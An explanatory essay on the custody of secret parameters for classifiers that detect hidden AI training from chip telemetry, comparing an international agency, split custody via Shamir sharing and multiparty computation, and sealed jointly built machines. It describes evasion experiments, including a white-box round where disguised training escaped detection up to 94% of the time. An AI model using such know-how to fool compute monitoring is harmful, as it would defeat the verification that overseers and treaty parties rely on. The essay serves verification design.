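# Who should hold the secret parameters of an AI workload classifier: an international agency, the treaty parties jointly, or no one for long

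## What is secret in a workload classifier and what a leak costs

A workload classifier is a program that uses measurements from AI chips, or from the cables that power them, to classify what the chips are doing as training a model, running one, or something else. Training builds or changes a model by adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. Several proposals for international limits on AI would restrict large training runs but not inference. The same chips do both jobs, so such a treaty needs some way to tell from outside which one they are doing.

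Reading the operator's code would show what a workload is, but few states would allow it. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that in some futures AI code will be about as sensitive as the location of a country's nuclear weapons. Power draw, temperature and memory use reveal far less, so a classifier that reads only these is appealing.

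The classifier itself then becomes a secret, because a state that knows exactly how it reaches its verdicts can try to alter its AI training until the classifier gets it wrong. In a treaty between rivals, every state that might guard the classifier is also under inspection. An international verification agency could hold the secret, or the treaty parties could hold it jointly so that none of them can use it alone. The parties could also disclose it after a while, or replace it so often that stealing it gains little. The classifier comes from a young literature on AI verification, the tools for sharing or sealing a secret come from cryptography, and most of the experience with international inspectors comes from arms control. How much custody matters depends on how much damage a leak does, which one 2026 experiment tested directly.

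### What training looks like from outside

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data. In the backward pass, the chip works out how each weight should change, and in the optimizer update it applies those changes. Inference has only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses roughly three times as much energy as inference (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). Memory speed probably limits the optimizer update more than arithmetic does, so the chip's activity dips briefly. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this dip has a distinctive mix of frequencies.

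In a large training cluster, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results together, about once a second, and the whole building's power draw rises and falls with this cycle. Inference has no such cycle, because a serving system adds and drops requests at every step. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector that tracks the cycle as it drifts, though they have tested it only on simulated power data.

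None of these differences cleanly separates training from other work. Inference includes both processing a prompt, which uses the arithmetic units heavily and can look a lot like training, and generating an answer piece by piece, which mostly waits on memory. Rahman and Tajdari measured arithmetic per byte of memory traffic for 286 configurations of non-training work on one type of chip, and 101 fell within the range typical of training. A fixed limit on a single reading would therefore misclassify a lot of other work as training, so a usable classifier has to track how the readings change over time.

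### From telemetry to a verdict

A classifier's telemetry is the set of measurements it uses. Rahman and Tajdari poll nine counters that recent Nvidia chips already keep, once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in and out of the chip. Their program divides these readings into windows, thirty seconds long in the headline results, and reduces each window to 166 numbers called features, such as the average and variability of power, the strength of any repeating pattern, and the speed at which memory fills up.

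The features go to a random forest, a collection of decision trees (400 in this case). Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a feature exceeds a certain value, and ends in a vote. The combined votes give a probability. One forest classifies the work as AI or non-AI, and another separates training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari withhold the absolute levels of power and memory from the second forest so that it cannot simply learn to recognise particular chips. Finally, the program flags the window if the probability exceeds an alarm threshold. An inspector looking for covert training would set the threshold low and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company that wanted to avoid bothering its customers would set it higher.

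A different kind of program needs no examples of training. Inspectors record a chip while it does permitted work that the operator has declared, and the program raises an alarm whenever later telemetry differs too much from these recordings. Scher and Thiergart proposed this method, with an inspector reading the code during the recording to confirm that the work is what the operator claims. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested it on one Nvidia H200 and a small model. The program flagged at least 99.9% of windows of prohibited training, including training under five kinds of disguise, none of them tuned to the detector. However, an alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may not be training. In Kimpson's test, the alarm stayed on 99.8% of the time during ordinary non-AI work missing from the declaration.

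### What there is to hide

Here, *parameters* means the features, the trained trees or weights, and the threshold, which together determine a classifier's verdicts. The reference recordings and the timing of measurements can also be secret. These five stay worth protecting for quite different lengths of time, and are listed from longest to shortest.

1. The choice of features rests on the physics of training, which changes slowly. Kimpson adapted his 25 features from the 30 that Gargiulo and Kulp had chosen, and all three research groups have published what they measure. A treaty body could still conceal which features it had picked, or any it had added.
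2. The trained trees or weights could last for years if nobody leaked them. When Rahman and Tajdari trained on eight chip models and tested on a ninth, accuracy was at least 99.4% whichever model they left out. Replacing the trees means training again, preferably on new data.
3. The alarm threshold is a single number, and its holder can reset it without retraining anything. It still matters to an evader, because it shows how much room there is. In Kimpson's test the hidden run that came closest to permitted work scored only 0.017 above the top of the range of error around the threshold.
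4. Reference recordings go stale when the operator changes its declared work, and sometimes sooner. A short reference that Kimpson made from a single day's run flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Their secrecy is partial at best, since they show the operator's own chips doing the operator's own work, and the operator can presumably make similar recordings for itself. Inspectors have more reason to worry about tampering: if undeclared training gets into the reference, the monitor can miss hidden training later and raise no alarm on declared work.
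5. The sampling schedule (which chips, at what moments) loses its value as soon as the measurement is over. Where monitoring is continuous there is no schedule to hide.

The expensive leak is therefore the trees, and they are what Rahman and Tajdari gave away in their experiment.

### The experiment with a leaked classifier

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and Tajdari at the University of Virginia. They made 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to current data-centre hardware, using about 117 GPU-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They tried to disguise 421 of the training runs as something else.

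The two researchers played both evader and defender for five rounds. In each round the evader added new strategies, reaching 20 families by the end, and the defender then retrained the classifier on what it had seen. Their main result is 98.2% accuracy at telling training from everything else, measured on 1,396 runs, nearly the whole collection. These included disguised runs, but the classifier had usually trained on other runs with the same disguise. Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier by holding out one family of strategies at a time, and that test is a better guide for an inspector. Average accuracy on the unseen family was 95.2%, or 92.2% including the strategies that used the classifier's internals. Accuracy was below 90% on five of the 20 families.

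| Round | Detection by the classifier already in place | Detection after retraining, with the tested strategy held out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% |
| 5, evader has the internals | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Each range covers the strategies of that round. The figures in the right-hand column rise over the first four rounds because the classifier detects new disguises better as it is trained on more of them. In the fifth round, Rahman and Tajdari gave the evader the internals of the fourth-round classifier, including its parameters. Security researchers call this white-box access. The evader escaped detection up to 94% of the time. Retraining brought detection back to 100% for the strategies it included, but only to 43–87% for other white-box strategies. Rahman and Tajdari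 call the round a "disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the governing agency and stealing the classifier.

The 94% measures the effect of a leak that nobody has noticed. The 43–87% measures the effect that remains after inspectors have discovered the leak and replaced the classifier, when the evader knows only the previous version. Rahman and Tajdari leave further white-box rounds to future work, to learn whether an evader with access can always win and how much computing it would waste in doing so. The amount of wasted computing matters because a leak that lets a state hide training at a tenth of normal speed does much less harm than one that lets it hide training at nine tenths. The experiment gives no figure for this slowdown.

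The evidence is also thin. The fifth round has only two families, with eleven variants in total, and the ends of the 43–87% range are their averages. The evader's best result was 94%, but the old classifier caught other white-box strategies every time. The four families that spread training over several GPUs did not use the classifier's internals, and the classifier caught each of them at least 99.6% of the time in the held-out test. No one has tested whether a stolen classifier would help someone hide a run across thousands of chips, which is the main concern for a treaty.

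Some of the damage may be repairable. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests periodically updating the classifier and running the new version over old usage logs, which could expose breaches that the earlier version missed. This works only if someone keeps the telemetry and the new version catches what the old one let through. Based on the figures above, it would catch these breaches somewhere between often and just under half the time.

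### A second detector, without the leak

Gargiulo and Kulp tested a better sensor, a current probe clamped around the power cables of one H200 and sampled ten million times a second for five seconds at a time. The verifier owns the probe, so the operator cannot forge its readings in software, as it might with the chip's own counters. The 930 ordinary recordings cover 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. On models absent from its training data, the classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, against 55% for always guessing the most common class.

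Another 680 recordings came from four evasion strategies. With the tested strategy held out of the training data, the classifier caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The hardest, a relative of the one that gave Rahman and Tajdari the most trouble, it caught 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that looks directly for the dip of the optimizer update, and detection rose to at least 98%. (They compare their results with a mean of 98.2% on unseen strategies in the earlier study. Rahman and Tajdari's own figure for that, white-box strategies included, is 92.2%.)

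The 98% doesn't show how well the rule would handle an unfamiliar evasion strategy, because Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule after seeing where the forest failed. They also didn't try to evade the rule itself, and the evader had no access to the detector's internals in any of their tests. The evasion strategies cut training speed by 28% to 69% in the four models they measured. If white-box access lets a state evade detection with a smaller slowdown, that reduction is part of the harm a leak does. Neither study measures it.

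### Every holder is also a suspect

Rahman and Tajdari's thief has to break into the agency, but between rival states a break-in may be unnecessary. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the fear that verification is supposed to calm: each side suspects the other of breaking the rules, worries about falling behind, and races. A treaty that calms both sides has to be reciprocal, so each party both inspects and is inspected. A government that holds the parameters as an inspector therefore also holds them as the operator of its own data centres. Without leaking anything, it can check its hidden training against its own copy of the classifier. If the training passes, the other parties would see no alerts, just as they would if everyone were complying.

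The detection studies mostly do not address this problem. For deployment, Rahman and Tajdari ask for counters that the operator cannot tamper with, a signed channel for the readings, and a secure start-up procedure for the monitoring software. These measures help prevent someone from replacing the classifier with a permissive or backdoored version, but they do little to stop someone from reading it.

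The ways a secret of this kind can get out include theft by foreign intelligence services, leaks by insiders and leaks by suppliers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concedes that keeping the classification logic secret would be "challenging to do against state adversaries" and not feasible at all for agreements that depend on openness. Insiders could pass the secret to their home governments, which is hard to rule out when an agency's technical staff are citizens of the states it inspects. For the related problem of protecting an operator's code, Scher and Thiergart suggest inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country. Suppliers could also leak the secret, since they make the probes and host the chips on which the classifier trains. The field is small. Kimpson, and Gargiulo and Kulp, all took their measurements on an H200 hosted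 by one company, Amodo Design.

The remaining two routes to a leak arise from ordinary use. First, each verdict reveals a little about the classifier, and an operator that does not mind detection can vary its workload and watch which versions pass. Second, in a dispute the accused state will reasonably ask to see the evidence. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests the classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows that contained no training. At one window every thirty seconds, that is about 88 false flags per chip per day if the errors fall evenly. A working monitor would pool many windows before raising an alarm, as Kimpson's does. Still, any state caught by a single alarm will say it was false, and to rebut that the accuser may have to disclose the classifier to every party.

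Any custody scheme therefore has to pass four tests. The first is secrecy, which depends on how many people or governments would have to betray the arrangement before an inspected state had the parameters, and how soon anyone would notice. The second is availability, which means the monitor keeps running when a party withdraws, refuses to cooperate or loses its piece of the secret. The third is fairness, which means no party knows more about the classifier than the others do or has more power to direct it at a rival. The fourth is proof, which is the ability to convince a sceptical third party that an alarm came from the agreed classifier, on genuine telemetry, with a threshold that nobody changed afterwards, preferably without revealing the secret parameters.

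## The case for an international agency as sole holder

The most direct way to keep a classifier away from inspected states is to give it to an international agency. A treaty would create the agency, which would build the classifier, collect telemetry from every party's data centres, run the classifier on its own machines and report only the verdicts. No government would hold the parameters, including those that fund the agency.

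Arms control has relied on international agencies for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and checks that states have destroyed their chemical weapons. Both handle confidential information from states that distrust each other, but most of that information is about the states themselves. An AI agency would also have to keep a secret of its own from all its members. Nobody appears to have published a complete design for doing that, so a designer would have to combine arms-control rules with the equipment that banks use to guard cryptographic keys.

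### One copy instead of many

If ten treaty parties each held a copy of the classifier, one careless party could leak it. If only an agency held it, a state would have to steal the classifier before it could test whether its own hidden training would be detected, and the theft could fail or leave evidence.

An agency can also update the classifier quickly, since its staff could start retraining as soon as they learned of a new way to disguise workloads. If every update needed every party's consent, a state using that disguise would have good reason to delay the update by asking for more time to study it.

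The agency also needs nothing from the parties to unlock the classifier, so no party can disable it by withdrawing cooperation. A state can still cut off the telemetry that the agency needs from it, though. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), IAEA inspectors still had no access to some essential Iranian nuclear facilities in November 2026. The IAEA had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% as of June 2025, but it could not say how much remained or where it was. An AI agency that lost a state's telemetry would similarly have a good classifier but no data from that state to run it on. However, everyone would know which state had cut the connection, and monitoring would continue everywhere else.

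The arrangement is fair in the sense that no government would know the secret parameters. A small country without AI laboratories would have the same access to the classifier as the United States or China. The large states would still be better at guessing the parameters, since they have the chips and engineers to build similar classifiers.

### Building the classifier and locking it up

Agency staff would need to build the classifier themselves, because using a contractor would add another way for it to leak, and most capable contractors are based in states that the treaty would inspect. Single chips are easy to record, so an agency laboratory with a few of each common type could make a much larger collection than Rahman and Tajdari's. Recordings of clusters with thousands of chips are harder to get. The agency is unlikely to own such a cluster, so it would have to record one in some party's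 data centre, and that party would then know some of the classifier's training data.

The agency could divide the work so that few people know much. One team would make the recordings. Another would try to disguise training runs and would see only the verdicts. A third would choose the features and write the training program, which would run on an isolated machine that outputs an encrypted classifier and its test scores. No employee would need to see the finished classifier's decision trees, and no one could work them out exactly from the program, because a random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the data.

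These precautions protect less than they seem to. Someone who left with the recordings and the training program could train a classifier much like the real one and practise evading it. That practice may help a lot, since in Rahman and Tajdari's last round an evader who had seen only the old classifier often got past its replacement. The agency would therefore have to guard its training recordings about as carefully as the trees.

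The encrypted classifier needs a key, and valuable keys are usually kept in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key internally and never releases it. Banks use such modules to check card PINs, and the better ones erase the key if someone tries to open them. The agency could require two employees to present their credentials together to unlock the classifier, a rule known as two-person control, and could make collusion harder by pairing nationals of rival states. The agency would still be the sole holder, because both employees answer to it, whereas under joint holding each treaty party could hold part of the key.

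Most modules can do little beyond storing and using keys, so the classifier itself would probably run in the protected memory of a server beside the module, which chip makers call confidential computing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judged in its June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, that confidential computing was unlikely to be secure against everything a state can do. That matters most when the hardware sits in an inspected state's data centre, where the state can work on it undisturbed. The agency would keep its server in its own guarded building, so an attacker would first need to get in or get an employee's help.

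An employee who is allowed to submit any telemetry to the classifier and read the verdict can also test a planned evasion for a government, without copying any of its trees. The operating server should therefore accept only readings signed by sensors the agency has installed. Staff who need to test artificial readings would do so on a separate system, again in pairs.

### Running it from one building

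One agency could plausibly do all the classifying centrally. If each of Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings takes four bytes, a million chips would send about 36 megabytes a second. With thirty-second windows, the agency would have to classify about 33,000 windows a second. A forest of 400 trees would need about 13 million passes through a tree each second to do this, which a few ordinary servers could probably manage. There is precedent for sending readings to a distant headquarters, since the IAEA already receives encrypted data in Vienna from cameras and electronic seals in nuclear plants.

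Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe is much harder to accommodate. At two bytes a sample, a million probes running continuously would produce 20 terabytes every second. The agency could instead collect occasional five-second recordings of about 100 megabytes each from randomly chosen chips. Or a device in the data centre could reduce the recordings to features and send only those, but this would put the part of the classifier that computes the features inside the inspected state's building. The loss of secrecy would be tolerable if the agency used published features, but serious if it relied on secret additions.

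With central processing, the agency also learns a good deal about each party, such as how busy its data centres are and when it installs new chips. States will want that information protected. Existing inspectorates have detailed rules for this, some of which could also cover the classifier.

### What the nuclear and chemical rules provide

Under Article VII of the IAEA's Statute, staff may not take instructions from any outside source or disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information that they learn through their work. Member states promise not to try to influence them. INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement with states that have renounced nuclear weapons, requires the agency to take every precaution to protect confidential information and to ask only for the minimum it needs. The agency may share specific information about a state's safeguards with its Board of Governors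 and the staff who require it, but only as far as necessary.

An AI agency could copy most of this, but it would need to drop the exception for the board. The IAEA's board has 35 member states, and the Statute reserves seats for countries especially advanced in nuclear technology. An AI agency with a similar board would include the states whose data centres it most needed to watch. The board could still supervise the agency without seeing the parameters, by receiving verdicts, error rates on test recordings, a list of classifier updates and a summary of who had used the system. It could also decide how many false alarms the parties will tolerate, and leave the staff to choose a threshold that meets that target.

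Under INFCIRC/153, a state can also ask inspectors to examine particularly sensitive design information on its own premises instead of sending it to Vienna, as long as the information stays available for re-examination. Inspectors can keep such documents under an agency seal. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly allows plans and photographs needed only for inspecting one plant to stay there under lock and key. An AI agency could do the same with detailed telemetry. The raw recordings would stay in a sealed store at the data centre, and inspectors would open it only after an alarm. This would be a bad way to store the classifier itself, since the inspected state would have years to try to defeat the seal.

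The chemical convention has the more detailed rules. Its annex on confidentiality makes information confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the OPCW's Director-General thinks that disclosure could damage that state or the mechanisms for implementing the convention. The second ground suits a classifier's parameters, because they belong to no state but disclosing them would plainly damage the mechanism. The annex also requires classification levels, access only for those who need to know, and a written description of every post that specifies what confidential information its holder may see.

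OPCW staff may not disclose confidential information even after they leave, and they also sign individual secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. Five years would outlast most versions of a classifier that the agency retrains regularly, but a former employee's knowledge of how the agency chooses features and makes recordings could stay useful for longer. A sensible AI agency would probably also restrict former staff from working for a government's AI programme or a large AI company for some time. That would make recruitment harder, because most of the agency's engineers would otherwise work for such employers.

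The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before giving an employee clearance for confidential information about that state. This is reasonable when the information is the state's own, but the classifier concerns every party, so the same rule would give every party's intelligence service the names of the few people worth bribing. The agency would need a weaker rule, such as letting states object to nationalities or qualifications without learning who does which job. Vetting applicants would also be a problem, because an international agency can't investigate people as thoroughly as a national security service can, and asking their home governments to do it would mean relying on the states it inspects.

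Each time someone unlocks the classifier, the agency would need to record who did it, with whom, when and why. If each entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, nobody can later remove an entry without detection. An auditor outside the operating team would compare the record with door logs and work schedules. These checks wouldn't prevent theft, but they should help the agency discover it sooner and replace the classifier, which would make the stolen copy less useful.

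If there is sufficient indication of a confidentiality breach, the OPCW's Director-General must investigate. In serious cases, an employee can lose legal immunity and be prosecuted in a national court. A commission appointed by the member states handles disputes that involve both a state and the organisation. The organisation itself is not liable for what its staff disclose. These arrangements would cover a state that bribed an AI agency's employee, but the state would still know the parameters after the commission ruled. The more useful remedy for the other parties is that the agency can quickly train a replacement classifier without asking anyone's permission.

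### What proposals for an AI agency contain

Proposals for verifying AI agreements go into much less detail about the institution than about the hardware. In one arrangement described in a brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a company would notify its government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model. Firms that rent out computing power would check for that notification before giving the company access. The board also describes tamper-detecting power meters that could report their readings remotely, but notes that they can't show what the chips are computing. A workload classifier would try to infer this. The brief does not cover who would write the classifier, who would hold its parameters, or what rules would bind the staff.

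Two of its observations bear on the sole-holder design anyway. It calls for several countries to audit the hardware and software jointly, so that all of them can be confident there are no backdoors. An agency that shows its classifier to nobody can't offer that. The brief also presents monitoring built into chips as attractive partly because rivals find it hard to identify a third party that they all trust. Defenders of an agency can reply that the chips don't remove the need for trust, since someone has to design them and write the rules that they apply. Still, it is a real difficulty for a design that puts everything in one institution's hands. (The board's members wrote as independent scientists, and the brief is not UN policy.)

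*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concluded that states couldn't yet reliably verify rules on data-centre computation but could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme it favours combines special monitoring hardware in data centres with a data centre that all parties have checked, where computations could run without exposing anyone's private inputs. Such a data centre would be a better place for an agency to keep its classifier than an ordinary office building, because the parties could inspect the building and machines. The report's best practices include combining transparent infrastructure with secret test content. A sole holder could do the same by publishing details of its procedures and equipment while withholding the classifier's trees and threshold. The report separately discusses whether an international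 institution is desirable at all.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Rahman works, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training, track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. The draft would also prohibit research that endangers verification of the agreement. This ban, read broadly, could cover public research on fooling workload classifiers, including experiments like Rahman and Tajdari's. An agency would have to continue such work in secret, because its classifier would otherwise fall behind the methods of any state secretly doing the same research.

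In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University set out another group of proposals from US and Chinese security experts in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. The experts propose limits on AI in nuclear command systems, human control over serious cyberattacks, and a hotline for AI incidents. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, mentions no inspection agency and no monitoring of data centres, though its headline might suggest IAEA-style inspections. The question of who holds a classifier's secret parameters therefore doesn't arise. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals.

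### Whether such a body exists

As of late November 2026, no international body has the power to monitor AI chips. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The UN has scheduled a global dialogue on AI governance for May 2027, but the power to enforce any rules is unsettled, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

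The larger obstacle is political. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger verification systems, while the United States opposed a global regulatory body. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wanted countries to build their own institutions and share best practices. The American position doesn't strictly rule out a verification agency with a narrow remit, since that would be less than a global regulator, but it makes one unlikely soon.

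China's record is slightly more encouraging. IAEA inspectors already work there alongside Chinese nuclear authorities, and *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, suggests this arrangement as a possible precedent for AI. The precedent is limited because China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and the inspections cover only civilian facilities that it has offered for inspection. A classifier for AI training would be useful only if it covered the data centres that a government most wanted to keep private.

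Washington and Beijing have agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) notes that neither comes with any means of verification or enforcement. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the US government to use the talks to prepare verification measures. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a Safe AI Forum paper, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) think that arrangements acceptable to both countries still need research and testing. If the first agreement is between these two governments and doesn't include an agency, they will have no neutral holder and will have to decide how to hold the classifier's secret parameters between them.

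## The case for parties making and holding the secret together

Two rival governments that can't agree on an agency can each keep a piece of the classifier's secret, and neither piece is useful alone. The case for this arrangement, called split custody, starts from the lack of a third party that all rivals trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem as extremely difficult to solve.

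If custody is split, a thief has to steal from several holders instead of one, and no holder can secretly test its own hidden training against the classifier. However, the monitor then works only if several parties take part, and one of them may be the state about to be accused of a violation.

### Splitting a secret so that any two pieces restore it

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them restore it and any smaller number reveal nothing. When any two of three shares should be enough, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and the shares are three other points on that line. Two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, but a line through a single share could cross the axis anywhere.

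Suppose the secret is 62, and the arithmetic wraps around at 97, so that only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. Someone draws a random slope, say 20, which gives the line 62 + 20x. Its value at x = 0 is the secret, and its values at 1, 2 and 3 are the shares:

- State A gets 62 + 20 = 82.
- State B gets 62 + 40 = 102, which wraps to 5.
- The agency gets 62 + 60 = 122, which wraps to 25.

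Any two holders can now recover 62. A and B subtract their shares to find the slope, and 5 − 82 = −77 wraps to 20. One step back from A's share is 82 − 20 = 62. B and the agency get the same slope from 25 − 5 = 20, and two steps back from B's share is 5 − 40 = −35, which wraps to 62. A and the agency are two steps apart, so their difference, 25 − 82 = −57, wraps to 40, which is twice the slope. Halving it gives 20, and one step back from A's share is again 62.

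State A learns nothing about the secret from its own share. Its 82 fits a secret of 62 with a slope of 20, but it fits a secret of 50 with a slope of 32 equally well, and every other number from 0 to 96 also has exactly one slope that fits. More computing power therefore doesn't help. A scheme that needs three shares uses a parabola instead of a line, and schemes that need more shares use polynomials of higher degree. In practice the parties would encrypt the classifier and split only the key, using a modulus of about 77 digits.

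Holders can also refresh their shares without changing the secret, by adding a random line that passes through zero. Adding 33x to the example turns the shares into 18, 71 and 27, which still give 62. Someone who stole one old share and one new one would have points on two different lines, which together don't reveal the secret. Refreshing helps a treaty less than it seems to, because an inspected state is itself a holder and can keep its own old shares. Under a two-of-three rule, it needs to steal only one share, from any period, to combine with its own from that period. Refreshing helps when a state needs two or more shares besides its own, because it then has to steal them all between one refresh and the next.

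### Generating a secret that nobody has seen

Whoever drew the line in that example knew the secret. Distributed key generation removes this dealer by having every party draw its own line. For example, A might draw 30 + 7x, B 11 + 50x and the agency 21 + 60x. Each party sends every other party the value of its line at that party's position, then adds the values it receives to its own line's value at its own position. A's total is 37 + 61 + 81 = 179, which wraps to 82. B gets 5 and the agency gets 25.

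These are the same shares as before, because the three lines add up to 62 + 20x. Nobody has calculated 62, though, and no computer has held it. Each party knows only its own contribution and can make the total unpredictable to the others by choosing at random. To stop cheats from sending inconsistent points, the full protocols make every party publish commitments to its line, which the others can check their points against. (Parties can use related protocols to pick chips for inspection at random.)

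Joint key generation produces a random number, which can serve as an encryption key but not as a classifier, because the classifier's trees have to be trained on recordings of real workloads. This solves the storage problem, but the parties still have to decide where to train the classifier. If they train it on party A's computer, A has the parameters before anyone encrypts them.

The parties could train the classifier on a machine that they built together and sealed. Each party would feed in its own encrypted recordings, and the machine would output the trees encrypted under the joint key. This improves on an agency laboratory in one respect, because no party or employee would see all the training recordings. Alternatively, the parties could train under secure multiparty computation, which lets them compute a result from private inputs without showing those inputs to each other. Growing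 a forest this way takes much more computation than running one, because the program has to try many possible tests at every branch, over all the recordings. No one seems to have tried it on chip telemetry. In either case, a party could try to corrupt the classifier through the recordings it contributes, even if it could not read the classifier.

### Running the classifier on shares

Splitting the key protects a classifier in storage, but a monitor also has to run it. The obvious way is to collect enough shares on one computer, rebuild the key and decrypt the trees, which gives whoever controls that computer the whole classifier. Because a new window of telemetry arrives every thirty seconds, the parties would be rebuilding the key and exposing the classifier all day.

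Secure multiparty computation lets the parties run the classifier without combining their shares. Adding a constant is easy. If the secret 62 were an alarm threshold and the parties wanted to raise it by 5, each would add 5 to its own share, making 87, 10 and 30. These lie on the line 67 + 20x, so the parties now share 67 without having seen either number. Multiplication is harder, because multiplying two lines gives a parabola, which takes three points to determine. The parties have to split their results again and exchange the pieces to get back to a line. A decision tree is made of comparisons, and each comparison takes dozens of steps like this.

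In a two-of-three scheme, any two holders can open the secret, but the usual three-party protocol needs all three to compute with it. If one leaves, the other two can convert their shares into a two-way split without opening the secret and continue with a different kind of protocol, which is considerably slower.

The method lets each party run its share of the computation on a server that it built and guards itself, so no party has to trust a rival's hardware. The sensors could also split every reading into signed shares at the source, which would let the parties classify a state's telemetry without seeing it.

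Whether joint evaluation is fast enough depends on the size of the classifier. *Privately Evaluating Decision Trees and Random Forests*, by David Wu, Tony Feng, Michael Naehrig and Kristin Lauter (2016), describes protocols that could handle trees with several hundred tests in a few seconds. One party knew the model and the other supplied the input, which is an easier problem than the one a treaty poses. Even so, at three seconds a tree, running 400 trees one after another would take twenty minutes to judge thirty seconds of telemetry from one chip.

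Three-party protocols have since become much faster. In 2017, Toshinori Araki and colleagues computed more than a billion AND gates per second on three 20-core servers, with protection against one cheating server. AND gates are the elementary logical steps that require network traffic in these protocols. If each of a forest's 400 trees contains 255 tests, and each test compares two 32-bit numbers using about 32 gates, the forest needs about 3.3 million gates per window, which would take about three thousandths of a second at that speed.

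This assumes that the parties publish which feature each test reads and hide only the cut-off values. Hiding the features too, with a simple lookup over all 166, raises the computation to about 540 million gates, which takes half a second.

| | Feature used by each test is public | Feature used by each test is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gates per window | 3.3 million | 540 million |
| Time on one set of three servers | 3 milliseconds | half a second |
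| Sets needed to watch a million chips continuously | about 110 | about 18,000 |
| Sets needed to check one window in a thousand | 1 | about 18 |

These are estimates from gate counts, not measurements of a treaty system, and they could be far off. Trees grown without a size limit can have many more than 255 tests, but there are more efficient ways to do the hidden lookup. Araki's servers shared one fast local network. Between capitals, each round of messages takes a fraction of a second, and a window might need dozens of rounds. The resulting delay of several seconds hardly matters to a monitor looking for training runs that last for weeks.

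So private evaluation is practical for a classifier of a few hundred modest-sized trees if the parties accept sampling. Checking one window in a thousand still gives about three checks per chip per day, and a big training run uses thousands of chips. Continuous monitoring looks practical only if the parties publish the layout of the trees, and nobody has tested how much the layout alone would help an evader.

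With only two parties, one may also learn the verdict first and drop out before the other learns it. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no protocol can fully prevent this kind of unfairness when half the participants may cheat. A treaty would have to treat an unfinished computation as grounds for an inspection, because otherwise a state that expected an alarm could stop the computation and blame a network failure.

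### A sealed machine that the rivals build together

The other way to run the classifier is to combine the shares inside a machine that nobody can look into. The parties send it their encrypted shares, and it rebuilds the key in its own memory, decrypts the trees, classifies the telemetry and releases only a signed verdict. The classifier would run almost as fast as on an ordinary server, so sampling would no longer be necessary.

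It is hard to persuade both sides that the machine does only this. The most developed ideas come from the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) proposals, in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds an AI chip and a second processor that checks what the chip does. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two distrustful blocs could each design and make a processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one would be useless without a matching one in the other. The blocs could also put one's enclosure inside the other's. States outside both blocs could trust the result as long as they believed that the blocs weren't colluding.

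Requiring outputs to match would stop a doctored processor from changing a verdict or slipping parameters into the outgoing data. The processor could still leak parameters through radio emissions or power draw, so the enclosure has to block those leaks too.

For factory production, Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, staff from each bloc on site, and detailed tests on a random sample, perhaps one device in a thousand. If an attacker doctored 1,000 devices, there would be a 63% chance that the sample included at least one. A treaty that needs only a few classifier machines can be much stricter. It could have 40 built, choose two at random for use and take the other 38 apart. A single doctored machine would have a 5% chance of being put into service; otherwise, examiners would take it apart and find the tampering, assuming they could recognise it.

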